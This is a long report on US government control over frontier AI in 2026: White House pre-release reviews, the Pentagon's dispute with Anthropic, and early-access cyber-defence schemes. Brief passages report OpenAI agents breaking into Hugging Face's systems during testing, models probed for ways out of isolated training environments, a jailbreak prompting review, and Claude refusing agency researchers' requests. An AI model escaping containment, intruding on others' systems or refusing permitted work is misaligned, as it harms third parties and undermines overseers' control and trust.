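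Accounts differ on how much control the government had over which customers got access. Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to The Information, which Gold cites. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) likewise reports that officials approved each of about 20 partners. In its public announcement on 26 June, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Officials had a veto over customers if they could reject a partner, but not if OpenAI only sent them a list. The memo fits a veto, and it is more persuasive than the announcement because it was written for the people who had to carry out the launch, though it reached the public second-hand.

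Altman called the limited release "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. In its announcement, OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending computer systems. The company reluctantly accepted the process as the surest way to a general release within weeks.

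More tests followed at the Commerce Department's centre, with OpenAI's technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the general release. It took place the next day, 13 days after the limited release (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but did not name any. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that he approved of government testing as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick".

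### The framework the White House will not publish

The framework was due by 1 August. Three days before the deadline, Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that basic matters were still unclear, including the exact review process and what counted as a frontier model. On 3 August, the White House said officials had finished the framework on time. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

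OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the White House's framework, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on Axios. The next day officials briefed a handful of invited firms on the framework and told them it would not be published. They also announced plans for a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

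The June order is therefore the main official text that outsiders can read. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays further details that Axios obtained from three people connected to the order. The table lists the order separately from these leaks and from remarks by unnamed officials.

| Question | Text of the order | Leaks and unnamed officials |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does the review cover? | Those above a cyber threshold that the NSA's director determines | Leak: closed models that could endanger national security; open models are exempt |
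| How long does it last? | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Leak: a review cycle of 30 days |
| May the developer's staff use the model meanwhile? | No provision | Leak: only to a limited extent |
| Who learns the criteria? | Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Official: only developers and researchers who need them |
| Is the framework classified? | The benchmarking process is; no provision on the rest | Leak: yes. Official: information can be unclassified and still stay unpublished |

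The reported limit on staff use would add considerably to the order, which concerns release to outsiders. If the leak is accurate, a review delays part of the developer's own work as well as the launch, but Blaze Media does not make clear which employees or uses the limit covers.

The exemption for open models fits poorly with the order's purpose, because releasing weights is irreversible. Officials may have exempted open models because they expect the danger to come first from OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, which are closed.

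In September Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its next powerful model, Astra, and that the process had been "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even reveal that one took place. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner asked whether it also prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would affect Britain's institute, which had tested American models before their release. No published version of the framework had come to light by early December.

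The administration added a second voluntary arrangement on 29 September, when six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and audits. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies choose and pay the auditors, whereas under the June order government staff examine the models.

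### Is the review voluntary?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". Both argue that developers have no legal duty to submit a model but now do so because, since June, they have faced a credible threat if they refuse.

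Nobody disputes that the review is legally voluntary. The order does not require developers to take part or penalise those that don't, and Congress has not passed a statute that does.

It is harder to establish that the government threatens companies that refuse a review. Commerce had shut off Anthropic's models two weeks before OpenAI's limited launch, and the head of its export control bureau later told Congress that companies knew the bureau had tools to use if they did not follow the voluntary route. Developers have good reason to take that seriously. But Anthropic had reportedly told the government about Fable before releasing it, and the order followed the discovery of a jailbreak, so the case is poor evidence that Commerce punishes companies for refusing. It does show that an unhappy administration can do a developer serious harm without first getting a court's approval.

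Developers may also comply for reasons other than government pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST their models for years without being threatened, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support. Submitting a model for testing is therefore weak evidence of pressure. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 is much stronger evidence, because the product was finished and the delay went against the company's stated wishes.

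The White House denies that companies need government permission to release a model. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". According to the White House, meetings and tests are also voluntary.

The best reply is that the critics are describing how developers behave, not what the law says. OpenAI had a model ready and planned to release it to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it gave the model to about 20 partners, made changes in talks with two cabinet members, and launched once it believed officials were satisfied. Smillie reports that OpenAI spoke of a green light from the government's leadership. If a developer expects serious trouble for launching without approval, it will wait for approval whether or not the law requires it.

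The White House could answer that OpenAI never tested this expectation. OpenAI may have agreed because it wanted to keep the administration's goodwill or influence a framework that officials were still writing. If a developer declined a request and suffered nothing for it, that would show the White House was right, but no developer is known to have declined one.

"De facto licensing" is a fair description of the GPT-5.6 review. Too little is known about later reviews to apply the term to the whole framework, since outsiders do not know whether officials asked for any change to Astra or delayed its release. The arrangement also gives developers less assurance than a licence, which normally offers its holder some confidence that the product may stay on the market. Anthropic heard no objection before it released Fable, but the model was off the market three days later.

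In terms of the seven decision rights, the government gained a temporary veto over the release of GPT-5.6 and probably over the choice of its first customers. It obtained both through a request with no statutory basis. OpenAI still decided what to train, kept the weights and the revenue, and answered to the same board, so this was far from nationalisation.

### Secrecy, favouritism and the advantage of size

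There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen, which makes the result worthless. Scale AI, which builds tests with the government's centre, withholds its data for this reason, as its policy chief explains in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A detailed list of dangerous hacking tasks might also help attackers.

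The government can still disclose who must submit a model, how long a review lasts and who decides. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that review before release is reasonable in principle and compares it with export controls. For decades the government has published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware so that companies can work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes similar public thresholds for AI, based on computing power or capability. Either would be less precise than the length of an encryption key, because developers often do not know what a model can do until they test it, but companies would still know when to contact the government.

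Favouritism is the more serious worry, because secrecy would hide it. The Center for American Progress imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democrats, or delaying one company's model while releasing a rival's in which the president's family had invested. It also fears secret demands about what a model may say. These cases are hypothetical, and nobody has produced evidence that a review has worked this way. In its defence, the order ties coverage to a technical benchmark and involves several agencies, which limits discretion over which models are covered. But this does little to constrain the choice of partners, for whom the order sets no criteria beyond the purposes of innovation and the security of critical infrastructure. A company that suspected unfair treatment would also have no published standard to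 compare its case against.

Large developers have a further advantage because they have seen the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration largely left open-source developers out of its briefings and that a coalition of groups on the left and right wants the framework published. Semafor found that people in the industry were concerned that firms without a briefing would avoid the review because they know too little about it. A White House official told Axios that the government was working with far more companies than the three leading ones.

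The objection is also weaker because few firms build frontier models, and most start-ups will never come near the threshold. The objection matters most for a company just below the threshold, which has to plan a launch, and perhaps persuade investors, without knowing whether its next model will be delayed by a month or more. Publishing the procedure would remove most of this disadvantage without changing the classified tests.

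### The government's testers

CAISI, the NIST centre that tested GPT-5.6, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change follows an executive order of 29 September that, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

America's CAISI receives $10 million a year. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's institute. But in July, Transformer put the British budget at almost six times the American one, and the British staff at more than three times the size. Transformer credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. Even so, the British institute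 has more public results. The safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

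In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press describes the centre as having stopped publishing research, which is too broad. In October Scale released a test of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the centre, and in November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance. "Uplift" means how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Both publications concern methods and do not report how a new model performed in a government review.

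Technical findings seem to have had little influence on the summer's decisions. Transformer reports that the centre apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, but attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Lutnick's department employs the testers, and he negotiated with Altman himself. Under the June order, the NSA's director makes the determination on covered models, and the officials who receive the centre's evidence are not obliged to follow it.

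Two former officials told Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could alter or bury findings that embarrass the administration or the industry. Others think that being closer to the president would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and Transformer's account suggests that the centre's lack of influence was already a problem. Public summaries of the centre's findings would make them harder to rewrite, but the administration stopped those summaries.

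### If review reached back to training

The June order ties the government's access to a planned release, but some of the danger arises earlier. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a type of test that companies run before release. In October the British AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks were now emerging during development. The institute offered to work out good practice with the companies and did not ask for mandatory rules.

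OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes precautions that the company takes at its own discretion before releasing a model. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live access to the internet and has its strongest models look for ways out of this isolated environment. A model must pass one safety review before employees may use it for practical work and another before customers receive it. OpenAI also reports that it paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its own standards.

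A government that wanted to make such decisions would need a different kind of review. The NSA's benchmark measures what a model can do, so officials could not use it to identify a model that does not yet exist. They would have to select training runs in advance, perhaps by the amount of computing power a company planned to use, and even then they would miss capabilities that engineers add in post-training. They would have to inspect the enclosure and the monitoring as well as the model. One visit before launch would not be enough, because a model changes throughout its training. The government would probably need resident inspectors like those at nuclear power stations, which a centre with $10 million a year could hardly provide.

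The government would also gain more power than it has over releases, because its veto would extend to the first of the seven decision rights, whether to train a model at all. If officials stop a training run, the company may have nothing to sell the following year while expensive chips stand idle, whereas a delayed launch still leaves it with a finished model that its staff can normally use.

Existing law gives the government little basis for requiring a permit to train a model. The disclaimer in the June order covers the development of models as well as their release, so section 3 cannot support a training permit. Export controls apply to transfers, and a company that trained a model in the United States without giving foreign staff access to controlled technology would have exported nothing. A compulsory permit would probably need an act of Congress. The White House could still ask a company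 to pause training, as it asked OpenAI to wait in June, but the company would give up far more than two weeks of sales.

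## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

The export order and the White House reviews gave officials a say over when companies released their models. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, instead wanted the right to use an Anthropic model, which it already had, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic objected to two uses. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Courts in California and Washington have since reached opposite results on that declaration, each under a different statute.

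### The contract and its two exclusions

The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote it, had the emails between the two sides, and most of the facts she relied on were undisputed.

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work. Google, OpenAI and xAI received contracts with the same ceiling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over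 Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it could not read the department's prompts. It also could not alter a model or shut it down once it was running on the department's systems. The limits relied on the department keeping its promises, and Anthropic might never have found out if it had broken them.

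In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a departmental AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

The Congressional Research Service, relying on press reports, gives a different origin for the demand. It says Anthropic asked how the military was using Claude, and the department came to fear that the company would try to limit that use. Claude reportedly played a part in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's questions may well have hardened the department's attitude, but according to Lin's chronology, the department made its demand before the operation.

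### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, defines them as weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them, according to a Congressional Research Service summary. A human-supervised weapon also engages targets by itself, but an operator can watch and stop the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

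The directive sets out a process for approving autonomous weapons rather than banning them. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment lies in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and nobody has to approve each shot. For example, a commander could study an area, decide that releasing an armed drone there is lawful and sensible, and leave the drone to find and attack its targets.

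Anthropic's clause would have kept Claude from directing such a drone, even one that had passed the approval process. The clause would also have been harder to change than the directive, which Hegseth can revise on his own authority as long as he tells the defence committees in Congress within 30 days. He would have needed Anthropic's agreement to remove the clause.

There is little sign that the prohibition would have stopped anything the department was already doing. As of April 2026, no public evidence showed that it used Claude or any other frontier model in autonomous weapons. According to Fox News, the military confirmed that it was using AI tools in the conflict with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions. The department wanted to remain free to decide later, while Anthropic wanted a firm limit for as long as it considered its models too unreliable.

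Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so it does not affect the surveillance exclusion. Anthropic argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can legally buy some personal data from commercial brokers, and a model could combine scattered records on millions of people far faster than human analysts. A contract that allowed every lawful use would allow this unless Congress or a court forbade it.

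### From ultimatum to designation

From December 2025, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email. On 9 January, Hegseth instructed his officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. After that, exempting Anthropic would have required an exception to a department-wide rule.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy attended, and the government did not dispute her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production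 Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, Trump announced on social media that every agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that already relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no business working with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the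 military.

The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began dropping Claude within days. Michael set out the formal justification for the designation later, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and he cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

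That email is hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. The government also stopped claiming in court that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. By April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos.

### Exclusion from military procurement

Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another AI company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. A supply-chain designation goes further than cancelling a contract because it also stops other contractors from including Anthropic's products in what they sell to the department.

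Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives agencies a similar power but defines the risk more broadly (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). A challenge under FASCSA goes straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*), so Anthropic had to fight in two courts.

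| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | District court, California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, two votes to one |
| Position in late November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Lin had suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In her final ruling, she held that section 3252 applies to covert acts such as hidden code, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms is not a saboteur. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He never told Congress which milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, rather than from the intelligence official the department's rules require. The government conceded that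 no statute supported the ban on all commerce with Anthropic.

Lin also found that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its public statements and by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This decision did not undo Lin's injunction, which concerned a different statute, and in August Lin noted that the government had been obeying the injunction for more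 than five months. The Congressional Research Service wrote mistakenly that the decision had undone it.

In September the majority found "ample support" for Hegseth's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. They held that FASCSA does not require malice on the developer's part, and that the possibility of Claude refusing to cooperate during an operation was enough of a risk.

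Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA did require malicious intent. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", while Judge Neomi Rao described the model as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The different wording of the two statutes explains how one designation could fall and the other survive, but not why the courts disagreed about the motive. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, which supports that view. But its two exclusions were just as old, and the department had cleared the company for secret work while they were in force. Lin's conclusion that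 speech played a substantial part is more convincing, because Michael's own memo lists the company's conduct in the press among his reasons.

Some of the majority's evidence also looks weak next to Lin's findings. The majority relied on an incident in which Claude refused requests from researchers at one agency. Lin's record includes a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also considered it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. That is true of every company that sells AI models to the military.

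On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

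Anthropic therefore entered December with a partial victory. The government may not enforce Trump's order against Claude or the ban on all commerce with the company. But under FASCSA, the department may still make contractors remove Claude from their work for it. Mondaq notes that contractors don't have to act unless a contracting officer instructs them in writing. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government can now use a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against a domestic company whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs.

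### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act lets the government compel a company to supply it, whereas exclusion punishes a supplier by refusing its product. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The president can require a company to accept defence contracts it is capable of performing and to fulfil them before its other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and wilful disobedience is a crime. In 2020 Trump used the Act to press General Motors to make ventilators for Covid patients.

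Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act, so neither court had to decide how far it reaches. The answer probably depends on which of three things he demanded:

- **More of the same product, sooner.** If Anthropic were short of computing power, the government could require it to fill an order for Claude Gov before serving commercial customers. This is what the priority power is for.
- **The same product without the two exclusions.** Here the law is uncertain. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could point out that it had never sold Claude to the department without the exclusions. The government could reply that Anthropic already varied its terms from customer to customer, and that the Act lets the president set conditions when he allocates services.
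- **A new model without trained-in safeguards.** This is the most doubtful demand. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, and a retrained Claude would arguably be such an item.

The exclusions existed only in the contract, so the department could have received Claude Gov without them the same day. But training also teaches a model to refuse some requests, and Anthropic cannot remove this behaviour with a conventional software update. According to evidence that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted, the company has to train a replacement model.

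A government lawyer would argue that Congress wrote the Act broadly to cover unforeseen technologies, and that adapting a product for the army is an ordinary part of defence production. A lawyer for the company would answer that the power to prioritise orders does not include the power to redesign the product. Forced retraining would also invite constitutional claims about compelled speech and the taking of property. The company's argument is stronger against retraining than against removing the exclusions, because in the latter case the government would be asking only for what Anthropic already makes.

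Hegseth's two threats also conflicted, because the Defense Production Act is for goods the country needs and a supply-chain designation is for goods it cannot trust. Lin treated the threat to use the Act as evidence that the department did not really believe Anthropic was a supply-chain risk.

### A supplier's veto and a supplier's refusal

The department's best argument is that questions of military policy belong to democratic institutions. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the laws of war and surveillance, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier added its own list of forbidden uses, companies would be settling those questions instead. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business,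 but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders also told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the exclusions. Lin described this as an offer of flexibility and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions. The department's concern about having to call is still understandable, because a commander facing an incoming attack cannot wait for a company to respond.

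Anthropic's reply rests partly on its knowledge of its product. Amodei wrote that the proposals came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail. A carmaker that believes its brakes will fail on mountain roads may likewise refuse to sell the car for mountain driving, even if such driving is legal. Anthropic also argues that Congress is slow, so limits that follow the law will be too weak wherever legislators have not yet considered what a new technology can do.

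The reliability argument supports the exclusion for weapons better than the one for surveillance. Tests can show whether a model identifies targets accurately, and Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence. His objection would weaken as the models improved. Anthropic also had a reliability concern about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But its main objection to mass surveillance would apply equally to a perfectly reliable model. That objection is a political judgment, and the department has a fair point that it is odd for a supplier to make it.

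Even so, the democratic argument justifies much less than the government did. A supplier has a veto only if the customer cannot go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, though replacing Claude would take up to six months, and Anthropic described Claude as the department's most widely used frontier model. This inconvenience gave the department a reason to sign with a competitor, but not to forbid aircraft manufacturers to buy Claude for their offices.

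Congress could settle much of the disagreement. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could write the requirements of Directive 3000.09 into law or refuse to fund particular uses of AI. Elected representatives would then set the limits, and the department could not withdraw them on its own. Until that happens, the choice is between relying on the department's policy, which it can revise, and letting suppliers impose limits by refusing to sign contracts without them.

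### The terms OpenAI and Google faced

Hegseth's instruction of 9 January requires all contracts for AI services, whether with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, to allow any lawful use. The department must still obey the law and its own directives, but it can change those directives, and the supplier has no say in changes to either.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, which The Information published. His judgment carries limited weight because he was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place.

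A technical safety layer can block a request whether or not the user has promised anything, while Anthropic's contractual exclusions relied entirely on the department's good faith. But if a safeguard under an "any lawful use" contract blocks something lawful, the customer can complain that the supplier is not delivering what it promised. OpenAI's protection therefore depends on who may adjust the layer.

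Google holds one of the July 2025 contracts, with the same $200 million ceiling. Lin's ruling does not reproduce the terms of Google's contract or OpenAI's, so it offers no basis for ranking the two. Some employees of both companies signed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

In terms of the seven decision rights, the department wanted full authority over military uses. Anthropic kept its exclusions and lost the department as a customer, but any supplier that signs the standard clause without an exception grants that authority. Signing is formally voluntary, though a company that has seen Anthropic's designation may doubt whether it can safely refuse.

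### Control through military dependence

A military that relies on a few privately owned models will want stronger guarantees than a contract that either side can end. Four kinds of guarantee come up in discussions of military dependence, and parts of each already appear in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

| Form of control | What the state gains | What only an owner would have |
|---|---|---|
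| Guaranteed access | A service the company may not cut off | Control over prices, other customers and managers |
| A version built for the state | A model adapted to military work | The company's other models and its profits |
| Priority in a crisis | First claim on the company's output | Control in ordinary times |
| Power to override the developer | The final say over uses and safeguards of the supplied model | The right to direct what the company builds next |

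Guaranteed access protects the state against a supplier that withdraws. Trump and Hegseth demanded a crude version of it when they told Anthropic to keep serving the department during the phase-out, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A contract could do the same more fairly with a long notice period and agreed compensation. The company would lose the right to stop supplying one customer but would still run its own business.

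Anthropic and the department share control of Claude Gov, a version of Claude built for the government. Anthropic trains it, and the department and outside cloud companies test each new model before anyone may use it in operations. The department decides when to replace the old model but, unlike an owner, does not decide what Anthropic sells to other customers.

The Defense Production Act already gives the US government a form of priority in a crisis. Governments could also agree with companies in advance to reserve computing power and staff for an emergency. This would leave a company alone most of the time, though in a long war it might differ little from ongoing government control.

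A power to override the developer comes closest to ownership. The department already had most of the technical means to do this with the version of Claude on its systems, since Anthropic could neither monitor its use nor switch it off. It lacked the contractual right to ignore the exclusions and, as far as the record shows, the right to retrain the model itself. With both rights and a copy of the weights, it could keep using and changing that model without Anthropic's consent. It would still depend on Anthropic for new models, because the company's managers and researchers would answer to its owners. Models improve every few months, so if the two fell out, the department's model would soon be out of date.

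## AI in critical infrastructure and the state's say over access

Like the armed forces, operators of critical infrastructure want a claim on frontier models. These operators include power companies, waterworks, banks and hospitals, which run systems whose failure would endanger a country. In 2026 many of them sought new models before their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI set up early-access schemes and at first chose the recipients themselves, but by the summer the White House was helping choose them.

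### What a month's head start buys

A model that finds flaws in software helps both defenders, who repair them, and attackers, who exploit them. If both receive the model on the same day, attackers have the advantage, because they can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while a repair takes weeks to write, test and install. A limited release gives defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* calls this head start a "defender's window", which narrows as attackers catch up.

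Suppose a water company controls its pumps remotely with software from a specialist manufacturer. The manufacturer gets a new AI model 30 days before the public and uses it to check the software's source code. The model flags a possible flaw that would let a stranger send commands to the pumps without a password by entering an overlong login message. Because models also flag harmless or nonexistent flaws, engineers reproduce the fault on a test machine. They then write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and send it to customers. The water company tests the new version on a spare controller, then waits to install it until a night when staff can run the pumps by hand.

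The table gives two invented schedules for this repair, counted from the day the manufacturer receives the model.

| Step | Quick repair | Slow repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports the flaw | Day 2 | Day 2 |
| Engineers confirm it | Day 4 | Day 12 |
| Manufacturer issues a correction | Day 15 | Day 45 |
| Water company installs it | Day 25 | Day 120 |
| Public receives the model | Day 30 | Day 30 |
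| Time the flaw stays open after public release | None | 90 days |

On the slow schedule, attackers get the model while the manufacturer is still working on the fix, and then have three months to use what they find. This can happen without anyone being careless, because a waterworks cannot stop its pumps for every update and the manufacturer may have hundreds of other reports waiting. An early warning still helps if the manufacturer passes it on, because the water company can disconnect remote access, or limit it to a few known computers, until the fix arrives.

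The patch itself creates a risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what the manufacturer changed. Other waterworks that install the patch late are therefore exposed from day 15, before the public has access to the model.

A real head start may also be shorter than a month. OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before its general release, and even on the quick schedule the manufacturer would not have finished its correction by then.

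Repairs were already falling behind discoveries in the first weeks of Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to the maintainers of open-source software. Only 97 of these, about 6%, had a confirmed repair. Some maintainers may have had little time to respond, and the count leaves out repairs that Glasswing's partners made to their own software.

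Schneier is more suspicious in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He finds it odd that people had patched almost none of the flaws, and he objects that Anthropic withholds the details. He also denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right about that, the head start was worth less than it seemed, because attackers could already use comparable models.

### Glasswing and Daybreak

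Anthropic began with about 50 Glasswing partners and then added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* lists energy, water, health care and communications among their sectors. It cites Anthropic's estimate that a successful attack on any one of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model, which is sensible because an intruder in a partner's systems might also gain use of the model. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was also reportedly in line for access but had not yet agreed terms.

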